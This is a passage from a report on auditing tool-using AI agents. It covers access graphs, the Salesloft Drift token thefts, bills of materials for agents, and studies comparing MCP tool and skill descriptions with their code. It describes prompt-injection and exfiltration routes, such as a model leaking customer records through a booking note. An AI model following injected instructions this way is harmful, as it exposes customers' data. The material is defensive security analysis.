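| Remove the scheduler | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block email and remove the scheduler | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit the lookup to one record per ticket | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Removing the scheduler does more than blocking email because it removes a source, the only route to the mailbox and a channel. Ticket text, customer records and email would still form one complete combination. Blocking email, by contrast, leaves every combination that ends at the scheduler. The model could, for example, put a customer's details in the notes of a booking request. Chu notes that a defence at one component can't detect an attack routed through another, so even a very good email filter would miss those details.

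In the last row, an attacker can still take customer records through the same four combinations, but each ticket now exposes one record instead of 50,000, which the count doesn't reflect. How much this helps depends on how the record is chosen. If the model chooses it, an attacker who opens 1,000 tickets might obtain 1,000 records. The attacker gets only their own record if the lookup tool returns only the record of the ticket's verified author. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists aggregation bounds, roughly limits on what many permitted actions can add up to, among the main unresolved problems in authorising agents.

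The eight combinations aren't equally serious either. Two send mailbox text to the scheduler, whose vendor can already read that mailbox, so they matter only if the vendor passes the text on, perhaps in an invitation to an outside guest. To learn where an attacker could change something without stealing data, the company should count pairs of sources and actions, which gives 2 × 2 = 4.

The count of eight depends heavily on the assumption that any source can influence any call. Suppose the harness handled bookings in a separate session with its own context, and passed only a checked date and time between the booking and support sessions. The support session would have the ticket, the customer records and email, and the booking session would have the scheduler's replies, the mailbox and the scheduler. Each session would contain one combination, so the total would fall from eight to two without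 removing any tools. If the harness let free text pass between the sessions, all eight combinations would be possible again.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers stole data from many companies using credentials that Salesloft, a sales software company, held for them. Many companies used Salesloft's AI chat agent, Drift, on their websites and connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases. The connection relied on OAuth tokens, which let one service act in another on a customer's behalf without the customer's password.

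The path began inside Salesloft. Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm Salesloft hired. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded material from several code repositories and added a guest user. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services environment, took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections, and used them to reach the customers' data.

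*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers exported large volumes of data and then searched it for passwords and access keys to other services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attackers got in through the tokens and the third-party connection, as the FBI also described in an alert. Salesforce therefore received requests with valid credentials, and the thefts did not depend on a flaw in the platform.

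Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it, published a detailed account of its losses. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put credentials in support cases, but some had, and its staff found 104 Cloudflare API tokens (keys that let software use its services) in the stolen text. They found no suspicious use of those tokens and replaced them all.

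Those tokens could have extended the path from Cloudflare's support records into its customers' accounts. This suggests that the hypothetical support agent's ticket system may need to be marked as both an untrusted source and a sensitive store. If the company added it to the sensitive stores, the count would rise from 8 to 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

Checking for the trifecta would not have exposed this attack. None of the published accounts describes anyone manipulating Drift's language model, and someone who holds the token doesn't need to. A reviewer therefore needs a second search, which starts at each outside vendor, assumes that an attacker controls it, and lists everything reachable with the credentials it holds. In the support agent example, that search leads from the scheduler's vendor to the staff mailbox without passing through the agent. Even if the company deletes the scheduler from the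 agent's list of tools, the vendor can still read the mailbox until the company revokes its token.

Other companies' accounts show how much the details of an edge can matter. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which it said significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. It still had to ask three suppliers that connected to Drift whether they were affected, and one had not confirmed its status when Sophos published its advisory. Sophos's graph would have needed edges from Drift to those suppliers, but none from Drift to Salesforce.

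Okta, which makes login software, had connected Drift to Salesforce, and the attacker tried to use a stolen token to get into Okta's Salesforce account. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*, the attempt failed because the account accepted the connection only from approved network addresses. An edge label should record such restrictions, because a label with only the token and its scope would be the same for Okta as for a company that lost its data. CyberScoop reports that many companies don't set these restrictions, because the work is manual and needs information from every vendor in the chain.

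The first description of the incident also left out one of Drift's connections. On 26 August, Larsen and colleagues passed on Salesloft's statement that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, they reported that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised. A customer who had checked only Salesforce on 26 August would then have had to check every other system connected to Drift.

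An accurate graph would probably have helped companies respond, but it could not have stopped the thefts by itself. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that when Salesloft announced a security issue on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, it didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Cloudflare writes that it had no indication then that this might concern its own systems, and it heard from Salesforce and Salesloft only on 23 August. A record of which vendors held its tokens might have prompted Cloudflare to investigate sooner, but the attacker had finished copying its data on 17 August.

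Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes an attack through the same kind of path. Starting in late October 2025, attackers compromised Gainsight, another business application, and used its tokens to enter customers' Salesforce accounts.

### False alarms and missing edges

A graph built on worst-case assumptions will contain routes that an attacker can't use, for instance because the model refuses the attacker's instruction every time, or because a tool returns only a number, which leaves little room for an instruction. Programmers call this over-approximation, and it is common when software checks other software for security flaws.

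A graph that ignores time can also produce false alarms. Meta describes an agent that browses the web, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Such a graph would show all three properties and report a violation, even though the agent never has them all at once. Recording when each edge is active would remove that false alarm, but the reviewer must then check that the agent really loses the ability to communicate and can't regain it.

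Missing edges are more dangerous because nobody investigates a route that isn't in the graph. The scheduler's vendor holds its own token, so the company must ask what that token can reach. Shared infrastructure can also hide edges, as when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents communicated through a package repository. Memory needs its own node because it links sessions. Meta's rule counts properties within a single session, so two linked sessions could each pass even if they would fail when checked together.

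Both kinds of error are harder to find when an agent has many access paths. An agent with 10 untrusted sources, 10 sensitive stores and 10 outward channels has 1,000 combinations, and nobody will read 1,000 warnings carefully. It helps to merge nodes that share a credential and a level of trust, and to rank the remaining combinations by possible loss. It can also help to list the changes that would remove the most combinations. For the support agent, one note that the scheduler is involved in seven of the eight combinations is more useful than eight warnings.

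Software can collect much of the information. The harness's configuration names the tools, MCP servers return their descriptors, and the company's identity system lists its service accounts and their roles. Deciding which marks each tool needs takes more judgement. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Meta proposes that tools declare their Rule of Two properties, so that a developer's policy could allow a call, block it or send it for approval. If the graph's marks were based on these declarations, any errors in them would carry over to the graph.

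Automatic extraction still leaves work for people. At Microsoft, Abi-Antoun and colleagues needed a developer's help to explain their tool's results. A low number of false alarms is weak evidence that an extraction tool works, because a tool that finds few edges will raise few alarms. A better test is to plant a known path and see whether the tool finds it. A tool that read only the configuration of the support agent's harness would miss the staff mailbox and report 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 combinations instead of 8.

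## What should the record of tools, permissions, credentials and data contain?

To draw the support agent's access graph, a reviewer has to know which token the scheduler uses and what that token can reach. Somebody has to write those facts down where the next reviewer will find them. Software companies already do this for code with a bill of materials, a manufacturing term for the list of parts in a product. Government agencies have extended the idea to AI models, and several researchers to agents.

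### What a software bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, including the components inside those components. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* with 17 partner organisations in July 2026. It sets out 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, relationship to other components, hash value and hash algorithm. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The other nine fields describe the SBOM itself, such as who wrote it and when.

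Security teams use SBOMs mainly to find vulnerable components. When researchers report a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs for products that contain that library. CISA wants SBOMs to be complete enough that, if the library isn't listed, the company can conclude the flaw doesn't affect it. An agent's record would be most useful if it covered access just as completely. If the record didn't mention a staff mailbox, a reviewer could then conclude that the agent had no path to one.

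An SBOM can't support that conclusion because it lists software components, not permissions. The support agent's SBOM would list the code libraries in its harness but not the service account that can read 50,000 customer records. CISA lets SBOM authors leave out files that aren't code. Authors may include configuration files that affect security, but the entry for such a file identifies it without explaining the permissions it contains.

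The scheduler is even harder to document because it runs on the vendor's servers. CISA notes that cloud software changes so often that producing an SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the vendor and the customer. Even a perfect SBOM would list the scheduler's software components but not the token it uses to access the staff mailbox.

These minimum elements also apply to AI software, but CISA and its partners added no AI-specific fields. They refer readers to separate guidance from the G7.

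### The G7's minimum elements for AI

An inventory of this kind for an AI system is called an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) or an "SBOM for AI" (Institute for Security and Technology, *Driving AI Transparency*, 2026). The G7 countries' cyber security agencies outlined the concept in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published in June 2025. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group followed with *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, introduced that document in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) as guidance on what companies and public bodies can reasonably expect from such a record.

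The guidance is voluntary. Its 50 elements add to those for ordinary software and fall into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the record, when, and with what software |
| System level properties | 9 | The system's components, data flows, use of data and intended application |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, producer, training, licence and known limits |
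| Datasets | 10 | The origin, content, sensitivity and licence of each dataset |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, and operating figures such as uptime |

Models and datasets account for 23 of the 50 elements. The example datasets are for training, fine-tuning and evaluation, whereas the support agent reads customer records while it works. A company could list the customer database as a system component, but that entry wouldn't show who can read it.

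The "system data flow" element comes closest to describing an access path. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group gives as examples the source and destination of each flow, the interfaces of external services, the protocols that agents use to communicate, and two-way flows to external services. A company that followed these examples would record that the scheduler's replies return to the model, which the six-box diagram left out. However, the element can be a link, a reference or a description, so a link to the six-box diagram would also satisfy it.

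The guidance mentions agents in a few places, such as when it describes them as one kind of AI element within a larger system. It lists "tools used by the AI system" as an example of infrastructure software, alongside firmware and package managers. It covers permissions only through examples of security controls, such as access controls and role-based access. No element covers the operations a tool may perform, the scope of its credential or the actions that need a person's approval. The support agent's record could truthfully list "role-based access" without mentioning that the role used for the customer lookup can read every record.

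The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding an element for a system's autonomy to the list. It recognised that this could help in assessing the damage from a compromise, but decided against a separate element and noted that countries may handle autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. The list remains open to expansion. A company can currently use it to document what an AI system is made of, but has to add its own fields for what an agent is allowed to do.

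### AgentRiskBOM's ten layers

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a separate record of an agent's authority. The record links to the SBOM and AIBOM for details of code and models, so nobody has to enter those twice. Its fields form ten layers, which the table applies to the support agent.

| Layer | What it records | What it would add for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment and importance to the business | The team responsible for the agent |
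| Model | Provider, version, hosting, and a link to the AIBOM | The LLM that writes the replies |
| Prompt policy | Hashes of prompts, control over changes, trusted inputs, defences against injection | Whether the harness marks ticket text as untrusted |
| Tools | Source, protocol, descriptor, permissions, side effects and risk tier | That the email sender can send text outside the company |
| Memory and data | Retrieval sources, sensitivity, retention and retrieval logs | Whether text from one ticket remains for the next |
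| Orchestration | Framework, maximum steps, access to code, browser and network, isolation | How many steps the agent can take on one ticket |
| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, highest tool tier, approvals and emergency stop | Whether a person approves each email |
| Inter-agent | Delegation, shared memory, and how identity passes between agents | Nothing, since the agent works alone |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls, retrieval, approvals and memory writes | Whether an investigator could find the ticket behind an email |
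| Provenance | Who or what generated the record, timestamp, signature and links to other bills | Which version of the record the reviewer saw |

The schema also records the scope of each credential, where the company stores each secret, and how it replaces old credentials. It records prompts as hashes because Dutta and Moharir expect companies to refuse a format that makes them disclose confidential prompts or actual credentials.

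Because the fields have fixed types, software can process them. One program compares two versions of a record to find changes in authority. Another suggests controls. For a tool that communicates externally, as the support agent's email sender would, it recommends approval before sending and a list of permitted domains. A third calculates a risk score from six inputs: autonomy, the highest tool tier, data sensitivity, external exposure, persistence of memory, and weak governance, such as missing approvals or logs.

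### Testing AgentRiskBOM

Dutta and Moharir filled in records for 13 open-source agents, including the coding agent Aider, the document-retrieval agent PrivateGPT and the multi-agent system MetaGPT. All 13 records fitted the schema, and the layers were on average more than 75% complete for each type of agent. The format therefore seems to suit different designs, although fitting the schema doesn't guarantee that a record is accurate.

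The researchers then compared AgentRiskBOM with three older kinds of record on 16 capabilities, giving one point for full coverage and half a point for partial coverage. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, against 1 for SBOMs, 1.5 for AIBOMs and 2 for machine learning bills of materials. It earned full marks on 13 capabilities, on which the older records all scored zero. It earned half marks on software dependencies and model metadata, and nothing on the origin of datasets.

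The choice of capabilities largely determines this result. Most of the 16 concern agents, and two are features of AgentRiskBOM's own software: a comparison of versions and a score for how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident. A list with more entries on licences, component hashes and training data would have favoured the older records. The zeros may also slightly underrate the newest AIBOMs, because the G7's data flow element gives communication protocols between agents as an example, which would probably merit half a point. But the comparison supports the narrower claim that older records lack dedicated fields for tool permissions, approvals and credential scope, and the G7's text is consistent with that claim.

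Another test used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as tool poisoning, memory leakage and missing approval. For each category, Dutta and Moharir listed the fields a reviewer needs to notice the risk. To notice an "unsafe external action", for example, a reviewer needs fields for side effects, external endpoints, approvals and logs. AgentRiskBOM made 100% of the applicable categories visible, compared with 10.5% for a record like an SBOM and 20.9% for one like an AIBOM.

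That 100% follows largely from the researchers' choices, because they picked the categories, decided which fields would make each one visible, and designed the schema around the same risks. A lower figure would have meant that they had left out a field by mistake. The test is a reasonable check for such mistakes, but it can't show that a reviewer reading the record will notice the risks, or that the 14 categories cover the risks that matter. A harder test would compare how well reviewers find planted problems with and without the record, or use a list of risks someone else compiled.

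The risk scores averaged 53.5 out of 100. AutoGPT, with 71, was the only agent rated "High". None rated "Critical" or "Low", so the other 12 fell into the two bands between "Low" and "High". To check the formula, the researchers wrote a second scorer with different weights. The two scorers ranked the agents in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. But they gave the same label to only 6 of the 13 agents (46%).

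The labels therefore depend heavily on the formula and its cut-offs. A company that required extra review for every "High" agent might review different agents under the second scorer. If the second scorer also put most agents in the two middle bands, chance could have produced about as much agreement. The similar rankings are more encouraging, but both scorers came from the same researchers, and neither was compared with real incidents or experts' ratings. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide what to look at first, not to certify an agent. A company that wants a firm rule would do better to base it on a fact from the record, such as whether the agent can send email without approval.

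The researchers also scored how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident. They considered logging, log retention, protection against tampering, control of prompt changes, descriptor hashes and the origin of the record. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100 and retrieval agents 21.0. The exact numbers depend on another formula the researchers devised, and a company deploying one of these agents could add logs that the open-source project lacks. Still, scores this low suggest that deployers shouldn't rely on the software's default settings to preserve the evidence they would need.

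### Other bills of materials for agents

Chu argues that a software bill of materials (SBOM) is incomplete for an agent because the agent's behaviour depends on model weights, training, prompts and connected tool servers as well as code. Some of these load only when the agent runs. Chu therefore proposes an agent bill of materials (ABOM) that lists every component that influences behaviour. Chu calls it a conceptual specification and supplies a schema, a program that checks records against the schema, and 12 software tests. The tests can show that the program works, but not that the record helps a reviewer.

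Chu starts from what can influence an agent, while Dutta and Moharir concentrate on what the agent may do. An access graph needs both. The scheduler belongs in the record because its replies can affect the model and its token can reach a mailbox. A list of only influences or only permissions could leave out one of these facts.

A narrower proposal covers skills, which are third-party extensions that give an agent a new ability, such as searching the web. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, presents SkillFortify, software that generates a bill of materials for an agent's skills. It can also check a skill's declared capabilities against its code. The software uses four levels of access,

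$$\text{NONE} \sqsubset \text{READ} \sqsubset \text{WRITE} \sqsubset \text{ADMIN},$$

and raises a warning if the level it infers from the code exceeds the declared level. If a skill declares that it only reads files but contains a command that deletes them, for example, the two levels should differ. A separate file stores the hash of each approved skill.

This check is useful because the other proposals rely on someone to enter the permissions correctly. But it covers only the operations that SkillFortify can find in a skill's code and configuration. On a benchmark of 540 artificial skills, SkillFortify flagged about 97% of the malicious ones in two formats but 84% of the malicious MCP configurations, which contain less to analyse. Bhardwaj also notes that MCP servers declare the format of their inputs and outputs but not the capabilities they need. For the support agent, such software could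 analyse the configuration that connects to the scheduler, but not the vendor's code or the scope of its token.

### What the standard formats support

Other companies' software can read a record more easily if it uses a standard format. CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two in wide use. In its technical guideline on SBOMs, BSI (2025) sets minimum versions of 3.0.1 for SPDX and 1.6 for CycloneDX.

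Both formats have been extended to AI models and datasets. Dutta and Moharir cite a guide to AI and dataset bills of materials in SPDX 3.0. sbomqs' *Minimum Elements* is a developer's first attempt to match an early German list of AI elements to CycloneDX. It uses one component type for machine learning models, another for data, and a "model card" field for details such as training techniques.

Support for an agent's permissions is much weaker. Dutta and Moharir found no native fields for tool descriptors, tool permissions, approvals or credential scope in older bills of materials, and suggest adding an agent profile to the existing standards. They compared kinds of record, not particular versions of SPDX or CycloneDX, so a company should check the current specification before it invents a field. The company could put missing details in CycloneDX's general "properties" field, which the sbomqs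 developer uses for information about models. Another company's software could open the file but might not be able to interpret a custom property called "credential scope".

### An entry for the scheduler

None of these formats has become standard for agents, but a company can start with a table and convert it later. This entry for the scheduler is invented, like the support agent. "Data in" is the data the tool receives, and "data out" is the data it sends.

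| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Customer support platform team | Who is responsible for the tool and can switch it off? |
| Purpose | Find free times and book appointments for customers | Why does the agent need it? |
| Version | Outside vendor's online service; version unknown, because the vendor doesn't number its releases | Which software did the company review? |
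| Descriptor hash | SHA-256, 3f9a…c21e, computed on 5 October 2026 | Has the text that the model reads about this tool changed? |
| Credential references | A: API key, stored in the secrets manager as "scheduler-api". B: OAuth grant "scheduler-vendor"; the vendor holds the token | Which credentials would the company revoke in an emergency, and who holds them? |
| Scopes | A: request free times and bookings. B: read and change staff calendars, and read one staff mailbox; no expiry date or network restriction | What could someone do with each credential? |
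| Data in | The customer's name, preferred times and free-text notes | What can leave the company through this tool? |
| Data out | Free times, confirmations and free text, all untrusted | What can this tool add to the model's context? |
| Downstream systems | Vendor's servers, staff calendars, staff mailbox; vendor's subcontractors unknown | Where can the path continue? |
| Approval rule | None; the agent books without asking a person | Which actions need a person's approval? |
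| Logs | Harness keeps requests and replies for 90 days; vendor withholds its log of mailbox reads | Could an investigator reconstruct an incident? |
| Review date | Last on 5 October 2026; next on 5 January 2027, or earlier if the hash, a scope or the vendor changes | How old is this information? |

Comparing fields produces the most useful findings. The purpose is to book appointments, which requires calendar access, but token B can also read a mailbox. The owner should find out why and remove that scope if there is no good reason for it. Because "data in" includes free text, the model could put a customer's details in a booking note, and without an approval rule, nobody would see the note first.

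The entry needs both credentials because deleting key A would stop the agent from using the scheduler but leave the vendor's access to the mailbox in place. If the record listed only the harness's own key, anyone relying on it in an emergency would miss the vendor's access. The entry includes network restrictions because such a restriction protected Okta during the Drift thefts.

The credential fields name each credential but never contain the secret, because engineers, reviewers and auditors will all read the record. If it contained secrets, anyone who stole it would obtain them, as happened with Cloudflare's support cases. The name only has to be precise enough for the owner to find the right credential and revoke it.

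The descriptor hash changes if the vendor edits the descriptor, but the vendor could rewrite the service behind it without changing the hash. The company should put the descriptor's fields in a fixed order before computing the hash, or a harmless reordering will look like an edit.

A complete record would have similar entries for the other three tools, which makes 48 fields before the company describes the model, the prompts and the memory. The company would then load "data in", "data out", "scopes" and "downstream systems" into the access graph, because separate entries don't show the routes between tools. The graph will be accurate only if the entries are, and the scheduler's entry relies partly on what the vendor says.

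### Recording what nobody knows

The scheduler's entry contains two unknowns and one piece of withheld information. A blank field would be worse, because a reader couldn't tell whether the author had checked. CISA asks SBOM authors to distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding, after organisations complained that the 2021 rules left this ambiguous. Dutta and Moharir let authors mark a field as unknown, not applicable or inherited from another record. An agent's record needs all of these labels, plus "none":

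| Label | Meaning | Example from the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | The author checked and there is nothing | The scheduler's approval rule |
| Unknown | The author doesn't have the information | The vendor's subcontractors |
| Withheld | Somebody has the information but won't share it | The vendor's log of mailbox reads |
| Not applicable | The field has no meaning here | Delegation to other agents |
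| Inherited | The value comes from another record | The harness's code libraries, from its SBOM |

The company can investigate information marked as unknown, but to obtain information marked as withheld it has to negotiate with the vendor or choose another vendor. CISA advises authors to give recipients a way to ask about withheld security information, and accepts that recipients may treat an SBOM without essential component data as incomplete. Each unknown should also have the date of the last enquiry and the name of the person following it up, or it may still be unresolved at the next review.

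The access graph should treat an unknown as a possible path until someone resolves it. Suppose the company didn't know what token B could read. If it assumed the token could read nothing, it would undercount the combinations, just as a graph without the mailbox does. If it added an unidentified sensitive store behind the scheduler, it would get the correct count of eight without knowing about the mailbox.

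## How far do tool descriptions and vendor documents match what agents can do?

A company that documents an agent copies much of the record from other people's statements, such as tool descriptors, vendor web pages and lists of requested permissions. In 2026 several research teams compared such statements with the code of thousands of MCP servers and agent skills. They found many mismatches, most of them apparently accidental, although the share depends heavily on what a study counts as a mismatch.

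### Why honest descriptions go wrong

A model chooses tools by their descriptors and can't see the code, so an inaccurate description that sounds plausible may attract as many calls as an accurate one. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on servers that did the same job. A server whose description met their quality standard was chosen 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to polish their descriptions, but polishing doesn't always make them complete.

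Many developers also write the description last. Among 10,831 MCP servers, Wang and colleagues found 3,449 that gave the wrong meaning for a parameter and 3,093 that didn't describe what a tool returns. MCP's Python software development kit can build a tool's description from the comment at the top of a function, which a programmer may have written for colleagues. If there is no comment, the tool reaches the model without a description. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that 2,170 of 19,200 tools had no description.

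Developers can also leave functions out of a tool's descriptor because they don't think them worth mentioning. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a tool described only as looking up the weather also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have added these functions to improve recommendations, but someone who relied on the descriptor to fill in "data in" and "downstream systems" would still get both fields wrong.

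Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, found that many skills declared permissions they never used, especially for access to credentials, files and environment settings. The researchers, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, consider this consistent with skill developers copying permissions from templates.

They also classified 163,754 mismatches by intent, attributing 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. Rules and an LLM assigned these labels, and code is often poor evidence of what its author intended, so the split is only a rough guide. Careless authors can do harm too. *SkillPrivus* (2026), a study of privacy in agent skills, calls skills honest but negligent if they contain no malware and use only the access they were given, but use it for more than the user was told.

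### Comparing MCP descriptions with code

Shi and colleagues give a precise definition of a mismatch. For each tool, $\Phi_{\text{claim}}$ is the function its description claims and $\Phi_{\text{act}}$ the function its code performs, while $\Psi_{\text{claim}}$ and $\Psi_{\text{act}}$ are the disclosed and actual side effects. A tool is inconsistent if

$$\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}} \quad \text{or} \quad \Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}}.$$

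A tool's description doesn't match the tool if the tool does a different job from the one described or has a side effect that the description leaves out. This includes descriptions that claim too much as well as too little.

Their software, DCIChecker, collects a tool's description, its main function and the other functions it calls, up to three calls deep. It then asks an LLM in one prompt whether the description and code are consistent, and in another whether they are inconsistent, because the wording of the question affects the answer. When the answers conflict, the LLM reviews both arguments and decides.

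DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 11.2% of the 17,030 it could check and 9.9% of all 19,200. At least one flagged tool appeared in 775 of the 2,214 servers (35%). The most common fault, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that listed functions the code didn't have. Undisclosed side effects made up 24.8% and matter more for an access graph. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but the code placed the order immediately.

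To test the software, the researchers checked 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools by hand. They found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches, and reported that DCIChecker finds 97.5% of mismatches. That percentage is too high for the full dataset, in which unflagged tools far outnumber flagged ones. If 2.5% of the 15,123 unflagged tools contain a mismatch, DCIChecker missed about 378. With about 1,831 correct detections, it would have found

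$$\frac{1{,}831}{1{,}831 + 378} \approx 83\%$$

of the mismatches, and the true share of inconsistent tools would be about 13% instead of 11.2%. This correction rests on only five misses, so it is approximate. The study also covers only servers written in Python, and a chain of more than three calls could hide a side effect.

An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), compared the code of 10,240 MCP servers with their README files and manifests, which people read when they choose a server. Its software, MCPDiFF, used an LLM to summarise the features in the code and in the documents, then measured how similar the summaries were. For 1,393 servers (13.6%), the match was below 80%. One server's documents described a read-only connection to GitHub, but its code included a function that changed user information. Another server gave access to a brokerage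 service, but its documents didn't mention that it could submit and cancel orders.

MCPDiFF deliberately ignores features that the documents claim but the code lacks, and Li and colleagues report no test of its accuracy. Because a README is a summary, some of the features MCPDiFF flags as undocumented may be minor helper functions. It also seems likely to miss real mismatches. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt the method from its published description, their version found 90 of their 197 confirmed mismatches. But DCIChecker had found 192 of those 197 in the first place, so the sample doesn't allow a fair comparison of the two programs.

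Among servers with fewer than 10 GitHub stars, 53.5% fully matched their documents, compared with 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999 stars. Popular software probably has more features, which makes a full match harder. Severe mismatches, however, were rarer among popular servers.

### Comparing skills with their declared permissions

A skill is usually a folder that contains a file of instructions for the agent and sometimes scripts. The skill's author can list the tools it uses at the top of the instructions. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that this list pre-approves tools and doesn't limit the skill to them. At least one major agent uses listed tools without asking the user to confirm, and can still use unlisted ones. Listing too many tools therefore weakens a safeguard, while listing too few misleads anyone reviewing the skill but leaves the confirmation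 requests in place.

The researchers examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. An LLM read each skill's files and inferred what the skill could do, and the researchers compared this with the tools the skill's author had listed. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable settings (12.7%) listed any tools. Of those 770 lists, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% included something it didn't need, and 22% matched. The percentages add up to more than 100% because 157 lists had both faults.

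The 59% figure depends heavily on where the skills came from. Skill authors left something out in 88% of the lists on one marketplace, ClawHub, and 31% on the other, skillsmp. The comparison also excludes credentials because the format has no way to declare them, so such a list couldn't mention the support agent's service account. The scanner belongs to Metano Labs, where several of the researchers work, and nobody outside the project has evaluated it.

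Wu, Li and Liu obtained a much higher figure from 49,943 skills in the registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They sorted behaviour into 29 capabilities and compared those each skill declares with those its code and instructions contain. A mismatch is either an undeclared capability or a declared one that the skill doesn't use. They found at least one mismatch in 80% of skills, or 91% including mismatches that their software couldn't categorise.

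These percentages are high partly because the researchers count only a skill's metadata as a declaration. They count a mismatch when the instructions tell the agent to call a website but the metadata doesn't mention network access, even though a user who read the instructions would know about it. The software inferred 13.9% of the capability mismatches without finding a specific line that showed them. It also undercounts some dangerous behaviour because it can't follow data between files in JavaScript and shell scripts.

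A skill can also describe its access accurately and still have too much. *SkillScope* (2026) looked for actions that go beyond what the user's task requires, and confirmed them in 6,590 of 68,312 skills. The shares in these studies measure different things, so an average of them would be meaningless:

| Study | What the share measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Tools with a description that doesn't match their code | 11.2% of the tools checked |
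| Li and colleagues | Servers with less than an 80% match between documents and code | 13.6% of servers |
| Pandey and colleagues | Tool lists that leave out something the skill can do | 59% of skills with a list |
| Wu, Li and Liu | Skills with an undeclared capability or an unused declaration | 80% or 91% of skills |
| *SkillScope* | Skills that take actions beyond the user's task | 9.6% of skills |

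The first row is the closest comparison for the scheduler, because the scheduler presents a descriptor to the model. But the comparison is loose, since the vendor runs the scheduler as an online service, while all these researchers studied code they could download.

### When a document leaves something out

Most skill authors declare no tools, but their skills may still need them. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half of the skills in their sample could run shell commands, which give broad control over a computer.

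The same caution applies to security testing. According to Pandey and colleagues, ClawHub's documentation describes no mandatory review before publication. In *After the Party*, however, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found results from three automated scanners on ClawHub's listings. Both accounts can be right, since scanning isn't the same as a mandatory review, but someone who read only the documentation might wrongly conclude that skills aren't checked at all.

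AI developers publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. If a card doesn't mention outside security testing of an agent's tools, there may have been none, or the developer may have kept the results private. The deploying company should enter "unknown" in its record and ask the developer. A card also describes the product as the developer tested it, so it can't cover the service account that a deployer connects later.

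### Reading the code

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can find an upload or deletion that happens only in rare circumstances, and it can be done before anyone gives the tool real data. But it requires access to the code, and it shows what the code could do, which may include functions that nobody ever calls.

When an LLM scans a skill, its verdict can vary from one scan to the next. Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills and got the same verdict on whether a skill was malicious 84% of the time. *SkillProbe* (2026) adds that existing scanners don't consider attacks that combine several skills. A reviewer would have to look for those in the access graph.

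Bhardwaj, whose program SkillFortify compares a skill's code with its declared access, claims more than a list of warnings. He offers a proof that a skill which passes can't exceed its declaration. The program applies its four access levels separately to eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and the shell. Let $Cap_D(s)$ be the levels that skill $s$ declares and $Cap_I(s)$ the levels that the program infers. The skill passes if

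$$Cap_I(s) \sqsubseteq Cap_D(s),$$

which means that no inferred level is higher than the declared one. The proof has two steps. The inferred levels are at least as high as anything the skill really does, and the declared levels are at least as high as the inferred ones. Therefore the skill stays within its declaration.

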